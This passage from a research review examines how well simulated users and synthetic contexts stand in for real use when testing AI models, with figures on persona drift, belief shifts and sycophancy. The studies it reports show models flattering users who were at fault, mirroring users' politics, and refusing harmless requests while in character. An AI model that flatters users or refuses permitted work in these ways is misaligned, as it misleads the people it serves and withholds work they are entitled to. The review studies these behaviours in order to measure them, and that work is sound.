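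Prompting a simulator to behave more like a person can make some of its behavior less realistic. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar limit for simulated search users, who wrote 37.5 words per message while real users wrote 12.8. New prompts shifted such averages, but a classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones. Changing the simulator's weights worked better than prompting.

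### People with needs of their own

Zhou and colleagues' participants were also acting, and nobody was waiting for a refund. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, avoid this by starting from logs. Their framework, realsim, contains 1,000 real dialogues from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, in each of which a user spent at least four turns on one task. They cover 16 domains, from cybersecurity to song writing. A model summarises what each user wanted, a simulator pursues the same goal with a chatbot, and the researchers compare the two sets of dialogues on eight dimensions:

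- what users ask for and what feedback they give;
- the emotions they express, what they reveal about themselves and what they know;
- the length, vocabulary and errors of their messages.

Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while simulators that worked from a prompt wrote between 309 and 2,102. The highest figure came from GPT-5.2 with a persona made up to suit the task. It took as many turns as the real users, so it wrote about 300 words per message compared with their 21. Simulated users also gave much more positive feedback and talked more about their relationships, past and plans. The tailored personas made all three models that used them talk about these personal topics even more.

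UserLM, which its developers trained on real users' messages, came closest to human users on most dimensions, with 90 words per conversation. The test favored it, because some of the test dialogues came from WildChat, the source of its training data. On τ-bench, UserLM scored 62.0 on the overall index, below most general models, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Generating a history of several months requires both writing like a real user and following a complicated script, and a model that does the first well may still do the second badly.

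### Behaviour that simulators miss or invent

Averages such as words per message can hide whether a simulator covers the whole range of users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measures this range for 24 simulators. The study took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and each simulator pursued the same goals. A model then described how the user behaved in each conversation, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. These clusters resemble the cells in the first section, but the program chose them.

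A simulator has low recall if it rarely shows behaviour that is common among real users, and low precision if it often shows behaviour that is rare among them. (Recall in this sense has nothing to do with memory.) If P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, the two measures are

forward divergence = Σ P(c) · ln(P(c) / Q(c)),

backward divergence = Σ Q(c) · ln(Q(c) / P(c)).

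A high forward value indicates low recall, and a high backward value low precision. Both are zero when the shares match.

Suppose there are only three clusters, and 50% of real users give terse orders, 45% make full polite requests and 5% thank the assistant at length. Simulator X produces 2%, 93% and 5%. It has almost no terse users, and its forward divergence is 1.28 and its backward divergence 0.61. Simulator Y produces 30%, 25% and 45%. It still has terse users but far too many grateful ones, so its forward divergence is only 0.41 and its backward divergence 0.69. If a tester picks X or Y at random for each conversation, the shares become 16%, 59% and 25%, and the forward and backward divergences fall to 0.37 and 0.38, below those of either simulator alone.

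Mehri and colleagues found the same effect with real simulators, but it was weaker. They measure both kinds of error together with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. For coding, the two best untrained simulators, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored 0.246 and 0.248, and a mix of them scored 0.226. Two groups of real users differed by only 0.028, so mixing removed less than a tenth of the excess over that level. Mixing Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behave alike, gave 0.346, worse than Gemma's 0.297 alone. Many simulators resemble one another, so adding more of them often adds little variety.

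Gemini 3.1 Pro captured users who ask for alternatives or reject a solution, but it missed those who are terse, businesslike or commanding. It also invented friendliness, thanks and farewells.

The researchers also trained a classifier on these descriptions to tell real users from simulated ones. Its accuracy ranged from 90.9% to 99.6%, depending on the simulator. By the formula in the first section, even the lowest accuracy means the total variation distance is at least 0.82. The assistant may account for part of that distance, since the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5 and the real ones had talked to earlier ChatGPT models.

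### When a simulator is good enough

A simulator that is easy to recognise may still be useful for comparing assistants. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine models on a maths problem or a document. The participants rated the assistant after each conversation. A model then rated the same assistants in conversations with simulated users, and the researchers compared the two sets of ratings across 27 combinations of assistant and task type.

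With a plain simulator, the rank correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 with detailed user profiles, which covered traits such as message length, feedback style and what the user already knew. In tutoring, simulated messages shrank from 89.5 words to 23.5, compared with 15.5 for human messages. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, and a human one more than $5.

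The source of the profiles may explain why this result differs from those of the other two studies, where persona prompts failed. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from a real person's conversation, whereas the other researchers wrote general instructions or had a model invent a persona. Extracting profiles therefore requires some real data, though far less than a full human study.

The results also concern different quantities, namely success rates and rankings. A simulator that adds 14 points to every agent's success rate still ranks the agents correctly. That is enough for a developer choosing between two assistants, but not for a company that wants to know how often its assistant will fail customers. Even for rankings, a correlation of 0.77 across models ranging from Phi-3 to GPT-4o doesn't show that simulators can distinguish between two similar models.

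A third quantity that matters for dispositions is how the user reacts to what the assistant does. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined about 1,800 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, pushed back after 27.1% of both. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes corrected a claim its own character had made. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to the real difference but pushed back too often overall. Language models did the labelling, and one of the alternative judges found almost no gap for Luna, so the exact size is uncertain.

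### Asking a model what looks real

Most benchmark designers have no human conversations to compare with, so they ask a model whether the simulated user seems realistic. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) shows that a model can rate simulated users as more realistic than human-written ones. GPT-4o mini scored the user's side of 622 human-written dialogues from an older benchmark, API-Bank, and of simulated dialogues that began with the same requests. Overall, the simulated users scored 0.845 and 0.851 out of 1, and the human-written ones scored 0.737, or 0.772 without 54 one-line items. On realism alone, the simulated users scored about 0.76 and the human-written ones about 0.6.

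Gholami and colleagues don't conclude that the simulators are more humanlike than people. The simulated dialogues were longer, with more follow-up questions, and used a different assistant and different tools. The human-written ones were benchmark examples that often read like snippets, so they are a poor sample of real users. But the judge also seemed to give higher scores to cooperative, wordy messages, traits that separate simulators from people in the other studies. It didn't penalize vagueness either. In another comparison, GPT-4o mini's simulated users named about half as many concrete things per turn as Qwen3's and scored almost the same (0.858 against 0.862).

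Human judges can't fully assess simulated users either. In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators took simulated sessions for human 72% of the time and real sessions 75% of the time. Each figure comes from 16 transcripts, matched for number of turns. A person who reads one polite transcript can't know that half of all the simulated users are equally polite.

### From one conversation to several weeks

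All of these comparisons cover only short interactions. Realsim stops its simulated dialogues at the tenth turn, Dou and colleagues list their use of single sessions as a limitation, and Zhou and colleagues leave longer interactions to future work. Still, a history made of simulated sessions is at least as far from real use as the sessions it contains, because anyone who can tell one of those sessions from a real one can also tell the history from a real one.

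Small differences between simulated and real users also become easier to detect over many messages. On the τ-bench figures, labeling polite messages as simulated and the rest as real is right 67% of the time. If turns were independent, counting the polite messages among 50 from the same user would identify the user correctly more than 99% of the time. Real people are consistently polite or consistently curt, so the true figure is lower, but a model under test that reads months of such messages has many more chances to notice that the user isn't real.

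Simulated users also write more. At realsim's averages, 50 conversations contain 7,500 words from a real user and 15,000 to 105,000 from a simulated one. A memory system would have far more to store about the simulated user, and the information would be stated more plainly. That may make its recall look better than it would be for someone who sends a single four-word message.

Short tests don't show how people change. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) reported feeling closer to a chatbot over successive sessions and disclosed more about themselves. Users in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) brought a wider range of topics over time. But *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that Bing Copilot users pursued roughly 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task late in their use than early on, while less active WildChat users branched out. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) studied about 8,000 users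 and found that people settle into habits of phrasing within a handful of sessions. A designer could script any of these changes but would have to decide which simulated users show which ones.

Simulated users also change over a conversation because models drift from their assigned roles. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence that this happens within as few as eight rounds, as the conversation begins to influence the model more than its instructions do. If a simulated user grows warmer by the thirtieth message, the model may be portraying growing attachment, or it may be slipping back into its usual helpful manner. Restarting the model with fresh instructions for each session limits the drift, but then any growing attachment has to be written into the script.

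Testing with simulated users could understate or overstate a model's drift towards flattery. Suppose that over several weeks an assistant challenges a user 50 times and endorses her views 50 times, and that Huang's rates hold throughout. A real user would push back about 10 times after the challenges and 4 times after the endorsements, so the history would contain mild evidence that she prefers agreement. A user played by GPT-6 Luna would push back about 14 times after each set. If models learn from such patterns in their context, a history with Luna would understate the drift. Other simulators thank the assistant more than real users do, which might overstate it.

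## Contexts that grow from the model's own conversation

A simulated user supplies one half of a conversation. In real use the model itself writes the other half, and each reply becomes part of the context for the next one. If h is the history so far and u the user's new message, the model's reply is

r_t = f(h_{t−1}, u_t),

and h_t is h_{t−1} with u_t and r_t added at the end. A padded document or a scripted chat fixes the history in advance, so nothing the model writes can change what it reads later. Some researchers therefore run the model for many turns and let the context grow.

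### How one reply feeds the next

Suppose a model is more likely to agree with the user if it has agreed before. With a share s of agreeing replies in its history, it agrees next time with probability 0.3 + 0.4 · s. A tester who writes a history with 30% agreement will measure 0.42. A model that writes its own history agrees more, reads that, and agrees more again, until the share reproduces itself:

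x = 0.3 + 0.4 · x, so x = 0.5.

The scripted test correctly measures how the model reacts to one history, but not where the loop ends up. The loop also makes the distribution D of real contexts different for every model, since two assistants with the same users would build up different histories.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measured the equivalent of that 0.4 by having twelve models judge code, forum comments and meals after scripted histories in which 90% of the earlier verdicts were the same. These histories moved the verdicts by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty. In conversations that grew from the model's own replies, *Drift No More?* (2025) found that a model's distance from a reference model fluctuated around a stable level and did not keep growing, as in the example above.

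Models can also make more errors on long chains of simple steps once their earlier errors are in the context, and do better when only the latest turns are kept, according to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that larger models have the same problem, but that it goes away when a model reasons before answering.

### Debating, reading and being asked again

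Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a long task. They use "belief" to mean an answer or an action, not a state of mind.

In the talking conditions, two models discussed one of 30 moral dilemmas or 30 safety requests that one would answer and the other refuse. Each case was run three times. In a debate, each model argued for its own side. In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade the other with a prescribed technique, such as citing facts or appealing to empathy. In the reading condition, a model read up to 80,000 words of one of 14 political texts, from Burke to Marx, and summarised it. In the research condition, it looked up the same work on the web. Afterwards it answered survey questions on topics such as gun control.

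One dilemma concerns street artists who lack permits for their loudspeakers and projections. The model chooses between letting them perform and enforcing the rules, and a change in its choice counts as a shift. It also rates its agreement from 0 to 100. To measure behaviour, the researchers ask what it would do as a city official, and GPT-5 mini classifies which side the decision supports. For the political questions, the model uses simulated tools. As a border officer, for instance, it approves or denies an applicant whose documents are missing. A denial counts as support for stricter immigration controls, although an officer who was only following the rules would also deny the applicant.

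GPT-5 changed its choice in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate and in 72.7% after persuasion with facts, compared with 24.9% and 27.2% for Claude Sonnet 4. Grok 4 changed an average of 27.2% of its political answers after reading, across all 14 conservative and progressive texts. The paper's abstract attributes this figure to texts from the opposing position only. The shares ranged from 13.7% after *The Second Sex* to 51.0% after two of the conservative texts. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) describes Grok 4 as "trained on" conservative philosophy, but the texts were only in its context and did not change its weights.

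A good argument should sometimes change an answer, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a fault. Some shifts were also towards caution. Claude often refused the safety requests, which made it more likely to convince the other model that a request was harmful.

### How many answers would change anyway

A model can give different answers to the same question because it picks each token partly at random. If it chooses one side with probability p, two independent answers differ with probability

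2 · p · (1 − p).

If a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question with probability p, two independent runs will disagree 2p(1 − p) of the time, which is 18% for p = 0.9 and 50% for p = 0.5. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that two Claude models gave the same answer to identical moral questions 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, while OpenAI's Luna did so only 85.6% of the time. A before-and-after study of Luna would therefore find that about 14% of answers changed even if nothing happened in between. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) ran an insider-trading scenario in batches of 300 on seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that violation rates differed by 3 to 10 percentage points between batches with the same settings.

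Geng and colleagues tested whether the average share of changed answers was above zero. A share can't be negative, so random changes would also pass that test. They needed a control that asked the questions twice with either nothing or an unrelated book in between. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) includes a control in which simulated people answer the opinion questions without any discussion.

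The research condition can partly fill the gap. It used the same questions that were asked after reading, so the rate of chance changes should be similar in both conditions and can't be much above the research figures. The table shows the percentage of answers and actions that changed.

| Model | Answers, reading | Answers, research | Actions, reading | Actions, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
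| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

Reading a whole book clearly changed Grok 4's answers, by at least 16 points more than chance if this reasoning holds. For Gemini the difference is only 3.5 points. Actions changed about as often after either task, as they would if most changes came from chance or from the judge. Grok 4's results for single texts are an exception. After four conservative texts, 59% to 70% of its actions changed, compared with 10% to 27% after research on the same works. (Those single-text results average 32.5%, not the 23.3% in the summary, and GPT-5's answers after reading average 10.4%, not 13.5%.)

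The direction of the changes is better evidence of the texts' influence than the number of changes, because asking the same questions again can change individual answers but leaves the expected share of conservative answers the same. After the progressive texts, Grok 4 changed 20.2% of its answers, and its share of conservative answers fell by 15.2 points, so 17.7% of its answers moved towards the text and 2.5% moved away. GPT-5 changed 5.6% of its answers, 3.5% in one direction and 2.1% in the other. The net change of 1.4 points is hard to distinguish from chance.

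The debate results have no such comparison. Chance alone can't change more than half the answers on average, so it can't explain why GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers. GPT-OSS-120B changed between 22.8% and 24.4% of its answers in debate and under all five persuasion techniques. Either the model was easy to sway on the same questions each time, or the technique hardly mattered because many of the changes were random. A model that gives its usual answer 85% of the time would change about as many answers by chance.

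The score for the 0-to-100 ratings is biased upward because Geng and colleagues count movement away from the first answer's side as positive. Suppose a model answers 40 or 60 at random, with equal probability. Whether its first answer is 40 or 60, its next answer averages 50, so the average movement counts as +10. The score rises by 10 points even though the model's tendency hasn't changed.

To test what in a text causes the shift, the researchers blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to a question. Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its answers on selected topics after reading the conservative texts. They attribute the shift to a text's general framing, not to specific information. But showing Grok 4 only the closest sentences also changed 77% to 90% of the answers, so these tests don't separate the two explanations.

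The reading condition also involves little of the feedback loop, because the model writes only a summary of someone else's long text. In the debates, the model's own arguments make up about half the context.

### A hundred rounds in character

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, let conversations run for more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat. They told seven models, from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play fictional characters such as the vampire Lestat, and also ran each model without a role. Some dialogues were interviews with the character, while others consisted of requests that real people had typed, such as one for a shortbread recipe.

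Because growing a new dialogue for every test question would have taken too much compute, the researchers saved each dialogue, cut it at ten evenly spaced points and put the test question after each cut. With 102 rounds, the cuts fall after rounds 0, 11, 22, 34 and so on. The researchers used each saved dialogue for all five test sets and ran the models with randomness turned off, which removes most of the resampling problem.

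Models gradually lost their assigned characters, and this happened faster when the user asked for help than when the user interviewed the character. Their answers to personality questions became less like the character's and more like those of the same model without a role. Larger models stayed in character longer but still lost some of it. Models playing a role were also worse at following instructions than models without one. In the interviews, this gap closed on general instructions. In the dialogues full of requests, quality first rose and then fell, even for models without a role.

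At the start, models playing a character answered more harmful requests than models without a role, and also refused more harmless ones. Later they refused harmful requests more often, and in the interviews they refused more harmless ones too. Gemma 3 27B, playing a witch, helped with staging a massacre for a television show at round 0 but refused at round 102. A short test of a character would have overestimated how many harmful requests it answers later.

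The loop alone doesn't explain this, because the early replies were in character and a model that simply copied them would have stayed in character. The researchers suggest that the growing context weakens the effect of the opening instruction while habits from training persist. The comparison without a role shows that the models moved towards their ordinary behaviour. The refusals alone might have suggested that long conversations make models more cautious in general.

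### Taking the model's replies away

Another way to test the loop is to withhold parts of the conversation history. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took 350 real chats of five to ten rounds and had four models answer each user message after the first, given different parts of the history. GPT-5 then compared each answer with one written from the full history, for quality and for keeping to the topic. The table counts the models that did about as well as with the full history, or better, which is a generous criterion because it accepts small losses.

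| What the model saw besides the new message | Kept to the topic | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, replies cut to one sentence | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Only the latest exchange | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All user messages, replies deleted | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

So models need some of the earlier conversation, but often very little of their own writing. GPT-5 also classified the users' messages. Of those after the first, 36.4% were new requests that needed no history, 30.5% were follow-ups with concrete feedback, and 33.1% were follow-ups without it. Deleting the model's earlier replies hurt follow-ups most. A simple filter that chose for each message whether to delete those replies matched or beat the full history on 91.6% of GPT-5.2's turns, though this presumably includes turns where the filter kept everything.

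A model's old replies sometimes cause errors in its new ones. In one chat, the user asked for code that used UMAP, then asked for t-SNE instead, and the model carried a UMAP setting over into the new code. Claude Haiku 4.5 found this kind of carry-over in 104 of 729 turns (14.3%). The researchers then took 96 of the flagged cases, replaced the old replies with Wikipedia text or random code of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 problems disappeared. This rules out length as the cause, but the result is otherwise unsurprising, since an error can't carry over from a reply that has been removed. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if the model had answered again with the same history.

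In one of these runs, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "garbage text" in its earlier replies, which it hadn't written. A model apparently treats any text in the assistant's turns as its own. This matters for LongMemEval, where other models wrote the assistant's replies, and for *ContextEcho* (2026), which gives the same recorded coding session to 23 models to see whether their behaviour drifts.

Test results can depend on which model wrote the earlier replies. In Huang and colleagues' main test, the replies came from logs of conversations with other models, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better with the full history than with the old replies deleted. When the two models were given their own earlier replies instead, they did better with those replies deleted, though some of the margins were slight. The logged replies came from products such as ChatGPT and perhaps contained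 fewer mistakes than these small models make. A developer who tested either model only on another model's replies would have wrongly chosen to keep the full history.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, deleted replies that the models had written themselves. They replayed 2,973 simulated conversations in which the user reveals a task bit by bit, with each earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged." Scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a subset, a short replacement and one as long as the original helped equally, so shortening the context wasn't what helped. They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and in 63.7% of them at least one replacement improved the outcome. With about six tries per conversation, though, a 10% chance of a lucky improvement each time would already give

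1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%.

### The missing user

When testers run the model to build a long conversation, it writes its own half, but the user's half is still artificial in these studies. In a debate, the partner is a model that never changes the subject. The requests in the 100-round dialogues came from real people, but they were drawn from many people and shuffled, so no single user is pursuing a goal. Replayed chats keep one person's aims, but that person wrote each message in response to a different reply, so the recorded user may still complain about a problem that the new reply has solved.

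These contexts also have no pauses. Geng and colleagues asked their questions immediately after the task and don't know how long the shifts last. A user who comes back after three days with a new request may get an answer that hardly depends on the earlier conversation.

Real users can also leave. Huang and colleagues found that some people gave up on a chat and started a new one. If a tenth of users left after each round of a conversation that was getting worse, about one in 38,000 would still be there after 100 rounds. A test that always runs for 100 rounds therefore measures drift that most of those users would never see. Drift towards flattery could be different, because users who enjoy it have a reason to stay. The longest real histories would then contain more of it than the average across all users.

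## Two weeks of real use against matched synthetic chats

Unlike the tests in the last section, Jain and colleagues' study used saved conversations from recruited users who came back day after day. They measured how often models took a user's side after reading a real history, a synthetic chat of the same length, or a short profile of the user. Few other studies compare real accumulated context with a stand-in and measure a disposition instead of recall.

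### Collecting the histories

The participants were students at American colleges. More than 500 people filled in a screening survey, and 38 finished the study and passed its attention checks. For two weeks they used a study website for any text question they would normally have asked ChatGPT. The site ran GPT 4.1 Mini with the whole conversation so far in its context. On average, participants made 90 queries over about ten days and accumulated 34,416 tokens. They could withdraw any exchange from the study but withdrew only 14 queries in total.

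Twenty of the 38 people asked for help with writing, and 16 asked about money. One person asked 29 questions about dairy calves. Only six talked about their emotional well-being, so the histories contain little of the intimacy that might make a model less likely to contradict someone.

Jain and colleagues removed every exchange that mentioned GPT from each history, then gave the history to five models as context. As the synthetic stand-in, they used random conversations from UltraChat, up to the same length, which contain nothing about the participant. UltraChat is a model-written collection that also supplies some of LongMemEval's filler. For the third kind of context, a model condensed the history into a memory profile of at most 20 sentences about the participant's personality.

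### The advice test

The test questions came from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was at fault. Jain and colleagues chose ten posts in which voters had blamed the writer. GPT-4o shortened them to 100 words or fewer, turned romantic partners into friends, and removed the writer's age and gender. In one, a traveller with a European visa goes to a free hotel during a 17-hour layover and leaves a friend who has no visa in a noisy airport. Each post ends with some version of "Was I wrong?"

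A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the asker had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic ones is small. Claude Sonnet 4 told the traveller that using the visa wasn't wrong but that the friend would feel abandoned, which GPT-4o counted as finding fault with the asker. Gemini 2.5 Pro told someone who had declined a place in a wedding party that the friend's hurt was understandable, which GPT-4o counted as taking the asker's side.

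To check the judge, three people labelled each of 300 replies. GPT-4o agreed with their majority 81.5% of the time. Any two of the people agreed with each other only 75.2% of the time, so the judge did about as well as the task allows. Errors still matter for the results. If the judge catches a share s of the sycophantic replies and wrongly flags a share f of the others, a true rate q appears as

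f + (s − f) · q,

and a true change of Δ appears as (s − f) · Δ. With 81.5% accuracy on both kinds of reply, s − f is 0.63, and a true rise of 10 points would look like 6.3. This shrinkage is harmless for comparisons as long as the judge errs equally often in every condition. But Jain and colleagues checked it only on replies without context and replies after a real history. A profile could change the style of a reply enough to change the judge's error rate too.

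The ten posts also lost details when GPT-4o shortened them, and Reddit's verdicts apply to the originals. In one post, the narrator asks a friend whose hair keeps ending up in the food to wear a hairnet. Many sensible people would say this was fine, so the share of replies that side with the narrator is a poor measure of flattery on its own. The change in that share when two weeks of questions come first is more informative, because the quarrel stays the same and the questions have nothing to do with it.

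### From replies to percentage points

Each model answered each post 38 times without context and three times with each participant's context, which makes 380 replies without and 1,140 with. Jain and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each model and each kind of context. For real histories it has the form

y = β₁ · context + β₂ · context · understanding + (terms for gender and politics) + (effect of the post) + error,

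where y is 1 for a sycophantic reply and 0 otherwise, and context is 1 if the model saw the history. Because y is 0 or 1, a β₁ of 0.12 means a rise of 12 percentage points. Understanding is the participant's rating of how well the model had guessed their personality, and Jain and colleagues included it only for the two models whose guesses participants rated. The effect of the post absorbs the fact that some quarrels are easier to excuse than others.

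A history that makes a model agreeable will make it agreeable in all 30 replies that follow, so the 1,140 replies from 38 people may contain little more information than 38 independent replies would. The researchers widened their error margins to account for this. They also corrected for making 15 comparisons by checking the k-th smallest p-value against a limit of 0.05 · k/15. GPT 4.1 Mini's rise with real histories had the tenth-smallest p-value, 0.026, which was below its limit of 0.033, so it remained significant.

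The table shows the changes in percentage points, with an asterisk for those that passed. The fourth column needs some explanation. In the regressions for real histories, β₁ is the change for a participant who is neither a man nor liberal, while the synthetic figure is an average over everyone. To compare like with like, one can add the other terms in proportion to the participants. Half were men, 17 of 38 were liberal, and six were both, so for Gemini the average is

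11.7 − 6.0 · 0.5 + 1.4 · 0.447 + 4.1 · 0.158 ≈ 10.0.

| Model | Synthetic chats | Real history (β₁) | Real history, average | Memory profile (β₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | +15.2* | +24.7* | about +23 | −6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +9.2* | +11.7* | about +10 | +45.0* |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | +5.3* | +4.5* | about +6 | +16.4* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.6 | +2.1 | about +5 | +32.7* |
| GPT 5.1 | −8.8* | +4.9 | about +2 | +2.8 |

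The table omits starting rates because the regression intercepts describe a single post, not the average. An earlier version of the paper, *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* (2025), gives average rates for two of the models. Without context, Claude Sonnet 4 sided with the asker 58.7% of the time and GPT 4.1 Mini 88.8%.

That version also shows how much the results depend on the judge. In the first version, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini both judged every reply, and the researchers averaged their verdicts. Real histories raised Claude's rate by 12 points, to 70.8%, and GPT 4.1 Mini's by about 2. With GPT-4o as the judge, Claude's rise shrank to 2 points, or 5 on average, and GPT 4.1 Mini's roughly doubled. The participants, posts and number of replies were the same, so the change of judge most likely caused the difference. Claude looked like the more easily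 swayed of the two models in the first version, but the second doesn't support that conclusion.

The nonsignificant results with real histories don't rule out an effect. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −3 to +7 points for Claude and from −2 to +12 for GPT 5.1. Halving these intervals would take about four times as many participants. GPT 5.1's result with profiles also depends on how the regression is set up. When Jain and colleagues put all three kinds of context into one regression, GPT 5.1's rise with a profile was 5.8 points and significant.

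### When the synthetic chats agreed with real use

For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, random synthetic chats produced almost the same average rise as real histories, within about a point. A developer testing only these models could have estimated the average rise without collecting two weeks of chats from 38 students. This is surprising, since UltraChat differs from a student's history in nearly every respect except length.

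Synthetic chats would have misled the same developer about GPT 5.1, which became almost 9 points less agreeable after them and, if anything, slightly more agreeable after real ones. Claude's agreeableness did not change significantly with either, but its average was 5 or 6 points higher with real histories.

The five models fall in the same order under both kinds of context, from Llama with the largest rise to GPT 5.1 with the smallest, although the last three are close enough for chance to have reordered them. Like simulated users in customer service, synthetic chats may be better for ranking models than for measuring the size of the change in each. In every model, the average change was larger with real histories than with synthetic ones, by half a point to 11 points, with an average of 5. Context itself seems to raise agreement in some models and lower it in others, and the presence of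 a real person in the context seems to add some agreement.

Jain suggested in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an MIT News article, that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. The synthetic result for Llama and Gemini fits this, but the study never varied length separately from content, and at the same length GPT 5.1 showed a fall with one kind of text but not the other.

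Llama's figures are the least reliable. The model often wrote gibberish with long contexts, and Jain and colleagues excluded those contexts. Synthetic chats caused this more often than real ones of equal length, leaving only 17 of 38 participants for synthetic chats and 23 for real histories, so the two figures describe different groups. Some of the remaining replies may also have been slightly incoherent. Incoherent replies seldom include a statement that the user was wrong, so the judge would have counted them as sycophantic, much as confused replies could be mistaken for cautious ones in the padding experiments on refusal.

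### Political views

The second test measures whether a model's explanations move towards the user's politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Participants saw two explanations for each topic from the same model, one written with their history and one without, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each reflected their views. They rated the two explanations differently 48% of the time.

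On average, having the history made no significant difference. It mattered only when the model could work out the user's politics. Jain and colleagues had each model guess the participant's views from the history, and participants rated the guess from very inaccurate (−2) to very accurate (+2), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each one-point increase in this rating was associated with a rise of 0.20 points in how closely Claude's explanations matched the participant's views, and 0.12 points for GPT 4.1 Mini.

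Claude declined to guess for 47% of participants and GPT 4.1 Mini for 21%. In one example, the conversation had been about statistics, lab results and professional emails. Claude replied that this gave it nothing to go on, while GPT 4.1 Mini described someone pragmatic, evidence-based and open to nuance. Many people would accept that description of themselves, so ratings of such guesses may partly measure how flattering they are. Showing participants a guess based on someone else's history would have revealed how often they accept a generic description as accurate.

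The regression has a related weakness. A generous rater gives high marks both to the guess and to the explanations. Because the regression sets understanding to zero for explanations written without the history, its estimate of the guess's effect would include part of that generosity. Comparing each participant's ratings of the two explanations avoids this, and Jain and colleagues found that the gap tended to grow in favour of the explanation with the history as the guesses got better.

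They didn't run this test with synthetic chats. UltraChat contains nothing about the participant's politics, so a tester who relied on it would probably have found no mirroring and might have concluded that long contexts are politically harmless. This crude stand-in was adequate for some models in the advice test, but it lacks the information this test depends on. A tester could instead invent a person with political views, but then there would be no real participant to judge whether the model had moved towards those views.

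### One long chat, written by one model

Participants wrote their own questions for their own reasons, but each had one continuous conversation for two weeks. In most products people open a new chat for a new subject, so the real histories resemble those of someone who never does. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that field studies, which put the test questions into people's own chat windows, would be more realistic.

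GPT 4.1 Mini wrote all the replies in the histories, so the other four models in the table read its replies as if they had written them. GPT 4.1 Mini is the more agreeable of the two models with known starting rates, so a model that copies the tone of those replies would become more agreeable in this test than in real use. Participants might also have steered another assistant differently. One could replay the students' messages and have each model write its own replies, though some messages would not fit the new replies. If Claude's rise then disappeared, the borrowed replies would be the likely cause of the rise.

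### The profile and the instruction to use it

The study's largest effects appear in the memory profile condition, but that condition changes two things at once. The model receives a summary of the user's personality and a prompt telling it to extract the key traits and use them in its reply. The study has no control that gives the same instruction with an empty or mismatched profile, so Gemini's 45-point effect could come from either the summary or the instruction.

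Three studies from 2026 help to separate the two. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models a short description of an invented user and no instruction to use it. They tested 250 posts from the same Reddit forum, again choosing posts whose writers had lost the vote. The replies became more validating and hedged more, but the models blamed the asker about as often as before. This suggests that Jain and colleagues' instruction caused much of the effect they reported. However, the descriptions were random combinations of traits, and a profile drawn from weeks of someone's messages might have more influence.

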